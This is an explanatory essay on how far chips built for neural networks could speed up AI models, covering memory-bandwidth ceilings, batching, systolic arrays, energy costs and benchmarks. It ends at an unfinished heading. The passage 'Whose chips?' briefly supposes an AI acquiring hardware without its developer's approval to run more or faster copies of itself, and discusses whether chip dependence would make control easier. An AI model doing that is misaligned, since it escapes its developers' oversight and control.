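# How much faster specialised chips could make an AI, and what limits building them

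## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are processors that do one family of calculations, here those of neural networks, faster or with less energy than a general processor. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips originally designed to draw images. Google and several other companies make chips designed only for machine learning. Even these have to run many different models, including ones invented after the chips were designed, and that flexibility makes them slower or less efficient than they could otherwise be. How much faster or cheaper could an AI run on a chip built specifically for it?

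People who worry about AI risk care about the answer because extra speed would make an AI more capable without a better way to train it. A model that reasoned exactly as well as it did last month, but fifty times faster, would get through a year's worth of reasoning in about a week. The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs can be faster*, points out that AIs which never become much more intelligent than people could still become much faster, since circuits switch far more quickly than neurons and no law of nature limits thought to human speed. New hardware takes longer to arrive than new software. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* estimates the lag at days to months for software, months for chip technology and years for chip production.

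### What the chips compute

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The weights are arranged in grids called matrices. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. It multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, makes an adjustment that takes little computation, then repeats these steps on the result with the next matrix, for a hundred or more matrices in total. The last result gives the next token. This whole sequence is called a forward pass.

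Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, counts one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model that uses all of its 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations for each token. Dettmers (2018), in *TPUs vs GPUs for Transformers BERT*, put matrix multiplication at about 90% of the computation in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Special hardware helps because the work is repetitive and a chip can do much of it at the same time.

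Developers use this hardware for training and inference. Training sets the model's weights by repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting them. Inference runs the finished model to produce output. As Steinhardt explains, the weights change constantly during training, so the chips must keep sending one another updates and store extra data about each weight, though they can process huge batches of examples together. During inference the weights don't change, so the chips load them once and then move only the much smaller lists of numbers for each token.

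### From general chips to specific ones

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a laptop, runs any program but does few things at once. A GPU is less general but does far more arithmetic in parallel. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) does one kind of work. The best-known example in machine learning is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which Dettmers describes as an engine for matrix multiplication and not much else. A hardwired chip is the most specialised. Its circuits contain one model's weights, so it can run only that model. It can be used only for inference, because training would have to change the weights, which are fixed when the chip is made.

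These types of chip have become less distinct. Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast interview with Reiner Pope, who runs the AI chip company MatX, has a chapter titled "A GPU is just a bunch of tiny TPUs". If that is even roughly right, current GPUs are already quite specialised, and a developer who moves from one to a purpose-built chip has less to gain than one who moves from a CPU.

### Three meanings of "speedup"

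Claims about faster chips mix up three quantities.

- **Per-user speed** is the number of tokens per second that a single user, or a single running copy of the model, receives. When it rises, one copy thinks faster.
- **Throughput** is the total number of tokens per second over every user at once. Throughput per watt or per dollar sets how many copies a given budget can keep running.
- **Training time** is how long the developer waits for a finished model. BERT's larger version took four days on 64 TPU chips, by Dettmers's account.

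A chip can be far ahead on one of these and level on another. Take two invented chips with the same price:

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Users at once | 100 | 10 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50 | 500 |
| Tokens per second in total | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Power | 1,000 watts | 1,000 watts |
| Tokens per joule | 5 | 5 |

Chip B is ten times faster than chip A for each user, but no better per watt or per dollar. A job of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 minutes on chip A and a little over three minutes on chip B, but each chip would take 33 minutes to finish a hundred such jobs. Chip B is better for a single long problem in which every step depends on the one before, while the two are equally good for a hundred separate problems. The table is not enough to work out training time, which also depends on how quickly many chips can exchange updates.

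Real products show the same split. In February 2026 OpenAI released a small coding model that runs at more than 1,000 tokens per second on a chip from Cerebras, a company that makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. Yet *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) says that GPUs "deliver the most cost effective tokens for broad usage". OpenAI was promoting the fast service at the time, so the concession deserves some weight.

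Comparisons between services also need care because an operator can trade throughput for per-user speed without changing the chip. Steinhardt works through the example of a small network of sixteen matrices on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. Processing one input takes about 330 microseconds, nearly all of it spent reading the weights from memory, while the arithmetic takes under two microseconds. With a batch of 256 inputs, the chip still reads the weights only once, and the pass takes about 400 microseconds. Each user waits about a fifth longer, but the chip does some 210 times as much work per second, which is why operators serve people in batches. The software engineer Sean Goedecke is fairly confident that Anthropic's fast mode uses small batches, while OpenAI's uses Cerebras chips, though neither company publishes the details.

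Steinhardt also estimates that an operator could make the pass *k*² times faster by splitting each matrix into smaller blocks across more GPUs, with each GPU doing only 1/*k* of the work it could. A fivefold loss of throughput would make the pass 25 times faster. But Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* adds a fixed delay for every exchange between GPUs, around 30 microseconds for one common operation on a machine with Nvidia's H100 chips, even if the exchange carries a single byte. With many GPUs and small blocks, these delays take up most of the time, and spending more adds little speed. GPUs therefore leave the most room for other designs at very high speeds.

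In August 2026, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second, which would put the standard service at around 54. Part of that 14-fold gap comes from the chip, but part may come from how many users OpenAI puts in each batch on the standard service, and the ratio alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Peak operations per second, the figure on a chip's data sheet, is no better a guide. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that such figures measure theoretical ceilings and compare poorly between different types of chip.

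People disagree about which quantity matters for an AI's ability. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum essay written when the H100 was Nvidia's newest machine-learning chip, argues for throughput. It puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what one H100 can do. At the time, a forward pass of a leading model took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations, so that much computation could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. The essay concludes that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The argument depends on a very rough figure for the brain. It also works best for labour that splits into independent pieces, and some of the most valuable reasoning may not split that way.

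Raising per-user speed can shorten a task only so much, though. OpenAI estimates how long a coding task takes by adding the time to generate output, the time to process the input, the time to run tools, and network delays. A faster chip shortens only the first two. If an AI spends six minutes of a ten-minute job generating text and four minutes running tests, a chip that generates text ten times faster cuts the job to 4.6 minutes, making it a little over twice as fast.

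### Whose chips?

"An AI" can mean two things in this question. In the ordinary case, a developer such as Google or OpenAI orders chips for its own models. It has money and contracts, can wait, and has no reason to hide what it is doing beyond commercial secrecy. In the other case, an AI seeks hardware for its own aims without its developer's approval, perhaps to run more copies of itself or to run them faster. The physics of the speedup is the same in both cases, but they differ in whether the buyer can get a chip made and whether anyone would notice.

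An AI of the second kind might not need new chips. The research group AI Impacts uses "hardware overhang" for a situation where enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software. Getting existing machines would then be quicker than ordering better ones, and custom chips would matter only later, if at all.

Dependence on a special chip could also make an AI easier to control. In *Poll*, Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021) asked readers of the forum LessWrong which variables matter most for how AI turns out. One reader suggested how much an advanced AI depends on unusual hardware. The reader argued that if the AI could run at a reasonable cost only on some strange new processor, governments or other groups would have a better chance of controlling who ran it, at least for the couple of years until somebody reinvented, stole or reverse-engineered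 the design. The reader still thought such control "pretty far-fetched".

### The early guesses

Another reader replied that they would be surprised if custom hardware gave an advanced AI more than a 100-fold speedup, and was willing to bet on less than 10-fold, "compared to the hardware used by other major AI companies". These estimates are still at the low end of the debate. The first reader answered that unusual hardware might plausibly save many orders of magnitude in energy but probably less in other respects, and said they had given the matter very little thought.

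The high end comes from a forum discussion of a Google method for laying out chips with machine learning, which TechPowerUp's *AI-Designed Microchips Now Outperform Human-Designed Ones* (2021) describes. A commenter who had worked on chip-design tools and supercomputers, but said they were not a hardware specialist, guessed that custom chips could speed up new kinds of model 10- to 1,000-fold and existing workloads 2- to 50-fold. The larger range was for models so new that no chip yet suited them, as transformers (the design behind today's language models) once were. The commenter imagined automated design producing the equivalent of a TPU within days of a new model's invention, instead of years.

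Somebody immediately objected that the moves from CPU to GPU to TPU had worked by raising the share of a chip's transistors that do useful arithmetic. That share cannot pass 100%, and the objector doubted that even a factor of ten remained. The commenter mostly agreed, guessing that TPUs were already within about a factor of four of the practical best for their kind of work, and that any remaining factor of ten for existing models would come mainly from designing chips around a particular model. The commenter also wrote that fully fixed silicon could be 100 times faster or more, which is hard to reconcile with that concession, but called it terribly impractical given the cost and delay of making it. A chip engineer in the discussion, pressed for a number, guessed that all hardware improvements together would give a factor of two within three years.

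A cryptography researcher, reasoning from bitcoin mining, suggested a far larger figure, that a dedicated chip might beat a GPU by a factor of 100,000, but conceded that neural networks were outside their field. Someone replied by asking why, if anything like that were available, people were still training models on ordinary Nvidia GPUs.

These are informal guesses from comment threads, and nobody backed them with a worked-out chip design. They are closer together than they look because they start from different baselines. The high guesser defended the figure of 1,000 by comparing with CPUs, and the reader who offered the bet had already called a 1,000-fold gain over a laptop's CPU obvious. Compared with the accelerators that large AI companies use, the two sides were arguing about whether a tenfold gain was still possible.

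## How a specialised chip saves energy and time

Whether a tenfold gain is still possible depends on how much of an accelerator's energy and time goes to things other than arithmetic. A general processor spends nearly all of its energy and time this way. Energy use also limits speed, because a chip can get rid of only so much heat. If a chip can draw 1,000 watts and each calculation uses 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), it can do at most 14 trillion calculations per second. At one picojoule each, it could do up to 1,000 trillion.

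### Where the energy goes

Chip designers still quote the energy figures that Horowitz (2014) gave in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* for 45-nanometre chips, a manufacturing generation from the late 2000s. To add two numbers, such a processor first fetches the instruction from a small on-chip memory, which uses 25 picojoules. Reading the numbers from its registers, the tiny memories beside the arithmetic unit, uses another 6. Most of the remaining energy goes to the control circuits, which decode and schedule the instruction. Lecture slides from IIT Guwahati give a total of 70 picojoules, compared with less than 1 for a circuit that only adds.

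The total is almost the same for a multiplication as for an addition. The table combines that breakdown with Horowitz's figures as John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford, showed them in January 2026.

| Step, on a 45-nanometre chip | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Fetch the instruction | 25 |
| Control | 20–40 |
| Read or write registers | 6 |
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 3.7 |
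| Fetch data from on-chip cache | 10–100 |
| Fetch data from memory off the chip | 1,300–2,600 |

The 16-bit multiplication uses under 2% of the energy of a 70-picojoule instruction. If the processor has to get one of the numbers from off-chip memory, the multiplication uses under a thousandth of the total energy.

Newer chips have made the imbalance worse. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) compares the old figures with Google's update for 7-nanometre chips, in which the energy for a 32-bit multiplication falls from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules. Fetching 64 bits from ordinary memory still takes about 1,300 picojoules. It takes between 250 and 450 from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in most accelerators. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit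 calculation and about 5 for reading a single bit from memory, so fetching one 16-bit weight takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it once.

Estimates of the energy needed to move data within a chip vary widely. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in a February 2026 Latent Space interview, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, that bringing a weight from the far side of the same chip can take 1,000 picojoules, while multiplying it takes less than one. The 2023 list gives 0.6 picojoules to move a bit across a chip, or about 10 for a 16-bit weight, so Dean's figure looks high for a single weight. By either estimate, moving the weight takes more energy than multiplying it.

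### Doing more per instruction

The simplest way to save energy is to have one instruction start many calculations. If an instruction has 70 picojoules of overhead and starts 128 calculations, the overhead is about half a picojoule per calculation. GPUs have worked this way for years, and since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. A TPU can process a much larger matrix with one instruction.

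A chip that handles fewer instructions also needs less silicon for control. In Hennessy's slides, control takes 30% of an Intel Skylake processor core and arithmetic takes 21%. In Google's second TPU, control takes 2%, arithmetic 39% and memory 44%. These figures give some support to the objection in the earlier forum discussion that the share of a chip doing arithmetic cannot pass 100%. Raising that share from 39% would increase the arithmetic hardware by a factor of at most about 2.6, and a chip that reached this limit would have no memory.

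A specialised chip can use far less energy than a general processor when the calculation itself is tiny. An 8-bit addition uses only 0.03 picojoules, so nearly all the energy in a 70-picojoule instruction is overhead. Because specialised hardware can avoid much of that overhead, *Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016) reports energy savings of up to 10,000-fold per operation. The comparison is with software on a general-purpose chip, so the figure is a poor guide to what a GPU owner would gain.

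### Smaller numbers

Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so a chip built for them can use fewer bits per number. Halving the width from 32 to 16 bits cuts the energy used by a multiplication from 3.7 to 1.1 picojoules, according to Horowitz's figures. It also halves the number of bits the chip has to move.

Google designed the multipliers in its second TPU around a 16-bit number format that its software already used (Jouppi, 2025, *Architectures for the AI Era*). To save space, the software kept only the leading 16 bits of each 32-bit number. The existing standard 16-bit format kept more digits but covered too narrow a range between very small and very large values. The second TPU multiplied the shortened numbers, kept every bit of each product and did the adding in 32 bits. The results matched those of the existing software exactly, and the multipliers were smaller. Developers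 could move a model between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs without changing its results.

Using only 8 or 4 bits takes more care. Four bits can represent only 16 values. In the simplest scheme, a group of weights shares one scaling factor and the chip stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7. With a factor of 0.05, a weight of 0.17 is stored as 3 and read back as 0.15. Dean favours very low precision with shared scaling factors because energy use depends on the number of bits moved.

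Google now builds the smaller formats into its hardware. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) report in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the matrix unit on the TPU 8t, a chip designed mainly for training, and lets larger parts of a model fit in on-chip memory. Jouppi warns that "One mistake in a billion can make the news", so the rounding errors still have to be harmless.

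Smaller number formats also exaggerate speed gains between chips. Google lists the TPU 8t at 12.6 quadrillion operations per second, while Hennessy lists its predecessor, Ironwood, at 2.3 quadrillion. The first figure is for 4-bit operations and the second is for 16-bit ones, so much of the apparent 5.5-fold improvement comes from counting smaller calculations. The saving from smaller formats will also run out, because designers have already halved the width three times, from 32 bits to 4, and only two halvings remain before a weight is a single bit.

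### Keeping data close

Sending a bit along a wire requires charging the wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. Lee and Bruck model the energy as growing with distance raised to a power between one and three, since long wires also need extra circuits to keep the signal clean. Reading a small memory next to the arithmetic unit therefore takes much less energy than reading a large one farther away.

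*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) gives the energy needed to read a 16-bit number on a 45-nanometre chip. A read takes 0.12 picojoules from a register file of 16 numbers, 11 from an on-chip memory of about 32,000 numbers, and 640 from off-chip memory. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers takes 0.62 picojoules, which is more than the register read but less than either memory read.

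Accelerators therefore carry a lot of on-chip memory, and their software is designed to fetch each number from outside the chip once and use it many times. The TPU 8i, Google's eighth-generation chip for inference, has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as the previous generation. A language model with 8 billion weights, at one byte each, would still fill the on-chip memory of 21 such chips.

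Dean says that spreading a small enough model across 16 or 64 chips, so that all of it fits in on-chip memory, can be "a big win". Building a whole product line on that idea is harder. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) cites the example of Cerebras and Groq, which designed chips around on-chip memory alone. Language models soon outgrew the chips, and both companies had to add external memory. Ma and Patterson work at Google, which competes with both, but the size of the models makes this point hard to dispute.

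### The systolic array

The TPU reuses data mainly through a systolic array, a grid of simple units that pass numbers to their neighbours. Researchers proposed the idea in the 1970s, but mainstream chip designers had largely forgotten it by the time Google started work on its first TPU in late 2013. That chip's grid measured 256 by 256 units.

A 2×2 grid is enough to show how it works. Suppose two users of the same model each have a list of two numbers, and the chip has to multiply both lists by one weight matrix. The top row of the matrix is 1, 2 and the bottom row is 3, 4. User A's list is 5, 6 and user B's is 7, 8. The correct results are:

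- For A, 5×1 + 6×3 = 23 and 5×2 + 6×4 = 34.
- For B, 7×1 + 8×3 = 31 and 7×2 + 8×4 = 46.

Each unit in the grid holds one weight. In every clock cycle, a unit takes the number arriving from its left, multiplies it by its weight, and adds any sum arriving from above. It then passes the sum down and the original number to the right. The first number in each list enters the top row. The second enters the bottom row one cycle later, so that it arrives with the sum it belongs to.

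| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) | Finished results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle | none |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = 23 | idle | A: 23 |
| 3 | idle | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = 31 | 10 + 6×4 = 34 | B: 31, A: 34 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8×4 = 46 | B: 46 |

The grid does eight multiplications in four cycles, without a separate instruction for each. A processor that handled the multiplications separately would read two numbers for each, 16 in all, and would also save the partial sums. The grid reads only eight numbers (four weights and four inputs), and the partial sums travel along short wires directly to the next unit.

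Half of the slots in this example are idle because the grid takes time to fill and empty. But each extra user adds only one cycle, so a thousand users would take 1,002 cycles and keep the grid busy almost the whole time. In a 256×256 grid, each input is multiplied by 256 weights as it crosses, and a full grid does 65,536 multiplications per cycle. Jouppi says the design reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold.

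### The memory limit

Once the arithmetic is this fast, fetching the weights takes most of the time. A language model must finish one token before starting the next. *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing models and accelerators together, describes each token as requiring all the weights to move from HBM to the arithmetic units. The on-chip memory is too small to hold them between tokens.

This puts a ceiling on per-user speed. Call the number of bytes the chip must read for each token *B*, and the number of bytes per second its memory can deliver *M*. Reading takes at least *B*/*M* seconds, so:

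**tokens per second for one user ≤ *M* / *B***

A model with 8 billion weights at one byte each has a *B* of 8 gigabytes. Hennessy lists *M* for a single Ironwood chip as 7,370 gigabytes per second, so one user can get at most about 920 tokens per second, or one every 1.09 milliseconds. At two operations per weight, the arithmetic for each token would take Ironwood about 7 microseconds at its peak rate. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their number would not produce the user's tokens any faster.

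By the same formula, storing the weights in 4 bits halves *B* and doubles the ceiling to about 1,840. Moving from Ironwood to the TPU 8i instead, whose memory delivers 8,601 gigabytes per second, raises the ceiling by only 17%, although Google advertises up to twice the performance per watt. The TPU 8t, whose memory is slower than Ironwood's, would lower the ceiling to about 820.

Some models divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token, which makes *B* much smaller than the whole model. But a model must also read its key-value cache (stored notes on the text so far) for every token, which increases *B*. The cache grows with the length of the text, so long documents lower the maximum speed.

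Splitting the weights across several chips multiplies *M*, since each chip reads its own share at the same time. Reaching 10,000 tokens per second, a target that came up in the Dean interview, would take 11 Ironwood chips for this model with no overhead. That speed would leave 100 microseconds per token, enough time for only three exchanges between chips at Epoch AI's figure of 30 microseconds each. A model split this way may need an exchange for nearly every layer, so very fast services need quicker links between chips as well as faster memory.

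Software can also get around the limit by producing several tokens for each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping the guesses up to the first mistake. In Dean's example, the small model guesses eight tokens and the large model accepts five or six. Five accepted tokens per pass would raise the ceiling from 920 to about 4,600, before accounting for the time the small model takes.

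Chip designers have found it much easier to increase arithmetic speed than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. In Hennessy's table, the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Google's chips rose 50-fold between the second TPU and Ironwood, while memory bandwidth rose about 12-fold. The price of HBM per unit of bandwidth also rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025.

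### Why operators serve many users at once

Those idle arithmetic units can work for other users, because the chip reads the weights once for a whole batch, as in Steinhardt's A100 example. On Ironwood, the 8-billion-weight model could in theory generate a token for each of about 156 users in the same 1.09 milliseconds, so each would still get the full 920 tokens per second. With more users, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and everyone gets tokens more slowly.

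The energy saving is just as large. The table covers the same model and uses the 2023 list's figures of 5 picojoules for each bit read from memory and 0.15 picojoules for each calculation.

| Users sharing each reading of the weights | Reading, millijoules per token | Arithmetic, millijoules per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 2.4 | 322 |
| 10 | 32 | 2.4 | 34 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
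| 1,000 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Actual energy use is higher than the table shows, because the table leaves out data movement within the chip and each user's key-value cache. Users share the weights but not their caches, so each extra user adds reading and takes up memory. Long conversations therefore reduce the number of people an operator can serve together. Still, batching the first hundred users cuts the energy per token by a factor of more than 50 without any change to the chip. Dean would prefer to serve one user at a time for speed, and argues for batching almost entirely on energy grounds.

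Training and reading a prompt don't face the same limit as generating tokens. The model already has all the text and can process many tokens in one pass, so loading the weights once serves many calculations. Ma and Patterson describe prompt reading as usually limited by arithmetic and token generation as limited by memory. They point out that Google and Nvidia had not yet designed a TPU or GPU solely for language-model inference, which leaves some room for a chip built only for generating tokens.

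### When the model doesn't fit the chip

A grid of fixed size works best on matrices that fill it. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that splits part of its work into blocks with a dimension of 64. This size is common in models designed for GPUs, but the matrix units in Google's TPUs are 256 by 256 and work best with multiples of 256. The chip fills the empty places with zeros and multiplies them anyway, which wastes time and power. If a matrix fills 64 of the grid's 256 rows, three-quarters of the units multiply zeros during that step.

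Engineers can write special software that packs several blocks into the grid. Google Cloud admits that this takes expertise and still doesn't match the model's performance on GPUs. Changing the dimension would fix the problem, but the developer would have to retrain the model because the existing weights would no longer work. Google has an interest in explaining away a poor TPU result, so its account of the cause deserves some caution, but its admission about GPUs goes against that interest.

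The problem also affects GPUs. Google Cloud warns that a model designed for one generation of Nvidia GPU may not make full use of the next. A developer that designs its models and chips together can avoid much of the waste, as Google does with its Gemma models. A developer that runs an existing model on an unfamiliar accelerator may get far less performance than the data sheet lists.

### A gain that comes mostly once

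Most of these savings come from removing waste, which a designer can do only once. If a calculation uses 70 picojoules, of which one goes to arithmetic, removing the other 69 makes the chip 70 times more efficient. Any further savings have to come from the remaining picojoule.

GPU makers have also copied the methods. On Nvidia's V100, arithmetic takes roughly three-quarters of the energy in the 4×4 matrix instruction, so a dedicated circuit could save only about a quarter on the multiplication itself. It may save more elsewhere on the chip. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (Dangi, Bandara and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed circuits with a small reprogrammable grid on eight common tasks, including matrix multiplication, at equal speed. The fixed circuits used 31% of the grid's energy and 27% of its area. The comparison was modelled on a 40-nanometre process, and the grid was much simpler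 than a TPU. It suggests that flexibility roughly triples energy use, which is close to the forum commenter's guess that TPUs were within a factor of four of the practical best.

The best-known attempt to measure this decline is *The Accelerator Wall*, a 2019 study by the Princeton engineers Fuchs and Wentzlaff. They tried to separate the gains from better transistors from the gains from better design. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, compares the difficulty to judging two racers by their times when one is riding a bike and the other is driving a Lamborghini.

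Fuchs and Wentzlaff used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much improvement a chip's size, manufacturing process, clock speed and power limit alone should produce. They then divided each specialised chip's actual improvement by this estimate and called the result the chip specialisation return. A return of 2 means the design does twice as much as the one it is compared with, given the same physical resources.

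For bitcoin-mining chips, throughput per unit of area improved 510-fold between the earliest and latest designs in the study. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and specialisation for only 1.7, with no improvement in the last two years covered. Miners therefore gained little from refining the design of dedicated chips, whatever they had gained by switching from general processors. This weakens the case for the 100,000-fold guess, which drew on bitcoin mining.

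The other cases look similar. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times faster and 34 times more energy-efficient, but the return for the best performers fell below 1, so they used their transistors slightly less well than the baseline chip. Between 2011 and 2017, GPUs became about four to six times faster at drawing frames in popular games, with returns between 0.95 and 1.44.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that gains from specialised chips will stall when transistors stop improving. They estimated that a large 5-nanometre chip could deliver about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45-nanometre one, but that an 800-watt power limit would cut this to about 300 times. Their study predates today's language models, and designers may have more to discover about a task that people still understand poorly than they did about video decoding. Even so, the bitcoin and video results are strong evidence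 against assuming that each new generation of custom chip will bring as large a gain as the first.

A later article, *Defying Moore*, estimates larger gains from better design and smaller gains from better transistors. It models how much faster a chip would run a language model if it were made with a 3-nanometre process instead of a 12-nanometre one. On the 12-nanometre chip, about 64% of the running time goes on arithmetic, which becomes 14.5 times faster. Another 26% goes on reading memory, which doesn't speed up, and the remaining 10% goes on other delays, which shrink by a factor of about 2.6. The new running time is 0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6, or 0.34 of the old one, so three manufacturing generations make the chip only 2.9 times faster. Going from 7 to 3 nanometres makes it 1.45 times faster.

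The article then proposes a 12-nanometre design, Galileo, that could outperform Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 and 5-nanometre H100. Part of the advantage comes from leaving out hardware that neural networks don't need, such as high-precision arithmetic and the GPU's very large register files. These results come from modelling rather than a manufactured chip, and the test programs were mostly older and smaller networks than today's language models. If the results hold, GPUs of that period still had a lot of removable waste. That is compatible with the accelerator wall, because the Princeton figures track how much specialised designs improve over time, while the Galileo results estimate how much waste remains in a GPU.

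Memory probably offers the largest remaining saving in the chip itself, short of building a model's weights into the circuits. Lee, who works for the memory maker SK Hynix, and Bruck calculate that doing arithmetic where the data is stored could cut energy use more than 30-fold. The evidence they cite is much less encouraging. UPMEM, which makes memory that works this way, reported a 20-fold gain in efficiency, but independent researchers found that it cut energy use by 11–20% on some database tasks and raised it by 58% on others.

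Ma and Patterson prefer to stack separate processor and memory chips closely together, which they expect to give two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. The main difficulty is cooling the stack. In his slides, Hennessy describes the easy gains from specialised chips as "largely harvested", while Dean still sees a "tremendous distance" to go in improving energy efficiency through better and more specialised hardware. Both could be right if the remaining gains come from new ways of joining memory to processors, which are harder to manufacture than another matrix unit.

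## Measured gains over current GPUs

### The first TPU

Google deployed its first TPU in 2015 and measured how much of the theoretical saving it achieved in a working data centre. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compares the chip with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, which Google was using in the same data centres. All three ran six neural networks that represented 95% of the company's inference work. The K80 and the TPU were both made with 28-nanometre manufacturing technology, so newer transistors don't explain the difference between them.

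On an average weighted by how much Google used each network, one TPU chip was 15.3 times as fast as one K80 chip and 29.2 times as fast as the CPU. The TPU only matched the K80 on one network but was 60 times as fast on another. A TPU server also did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server, or 25 to 29 times as much without counting the power of the CPUs feeding each accelerator. Google had used the second measure to justify the project.

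Part of the TPU's lead over the K80 came from a limit on response time. The developers of one network required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds, because people use a service less when it responds slowly. With 16 inputs per batch, the K80 took 6.7 milliseconds and handled 13,461 inputs per second. With 64, it handled 36,465 per second but took 8.3 milliseconds, which was too slow. The TPU met the limit with 200 inputs per batch and handled 225,000 per second, about 17 times the K80's rate. If the developers had allowed 8.3 milliseconds, the TPU would have handled between six and eight times as many inputs per second as the K80.

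The CPU and GPU used 32-bit numbers, while the TPU used 8-bit ones. When Google's engineers rewrote one of the six networks to use the CPU's 8-bit instructions, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. A similar gain on all six would have cut the TPU's lead over the CPU in work per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

The K80 was also soon outdated. In Google's servers it could do at most 2.8 trillion operations per second, against 92 trillion for the TPU. By 2017 Nvidia had the P40, which could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This cut the gap in peak speed from 33-fold to twofold, though the P40 used newer transistors and more than three times the TPU's rated power. Jouppi and colleagues replied that they couldn't know how much of its peak speed the P40 would reach under a 7-millisecond deadline, and that the TPU would have been roughly three times as fast with the K80's faster memory.

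Since the first TPU was tested, Nvidia has added matrix instructions and 4-bit arithmetic to its GPUs. Current GPUs therefore have the main features behind the TPU's 15-fold lead, which was measured against a chip that no AI company would buy today.

### Ironwood's speed and its price

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs a public benchmark called InferenceX. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) used it in September to compare Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, with the B200 and B300, two GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. All three ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, in an 8-bit format. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The token counts include the prompts, so most of the tokens counted are prompt tokens. The costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates for owning and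 running each chip.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that setting | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

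At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood was about 5% faster than either GPU. It delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, almost entirely because it costs less per hour. Dividing its tokens-per-dollar ratio to the B200 (1.504) by its speed ratio (1.052) implies that the B200 costs about 1.43 times as much per hour. The same calculation gives about 1.87 for the B300.

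At 100 tokens per second per user, the same hourly costs imply that a B200 was about 17% faster than an Ironwood TPU and a B300 about 22% faster. Ironwood's tokens were still cheaper. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the TPU does not outperform Nvidia's GPUs on raw speed across most of the range.

Ironwood's lower price benefits buyers, but part of that advantage comes from Nvidia's profit on GPUs. Nvidia could remove that part by cutting its prices, without changing its chips.

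Nvidia's GPUs can also calculate in 4 bits, which Ironwood cannot, and they keep their lead when they do, though the quality of the answers drops somewhat. The B200 was cheaper than Ironwood at a median response time of around 30 seconds. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs, did better still when separate groups of chips handled prompt reading and token generation. It delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood at moderate response times, even when Ibarra and colleagues priced Ironwood at Google's internal cost. Google divides the work this way in its own services, but it had not yet finished the software for outside customers.

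Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software, and Qwen3.5 was the first model they prepared for this test. Other models may fit Ironwood's grid less well. Some steps of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, can run at no more than half the chip's peak speed.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

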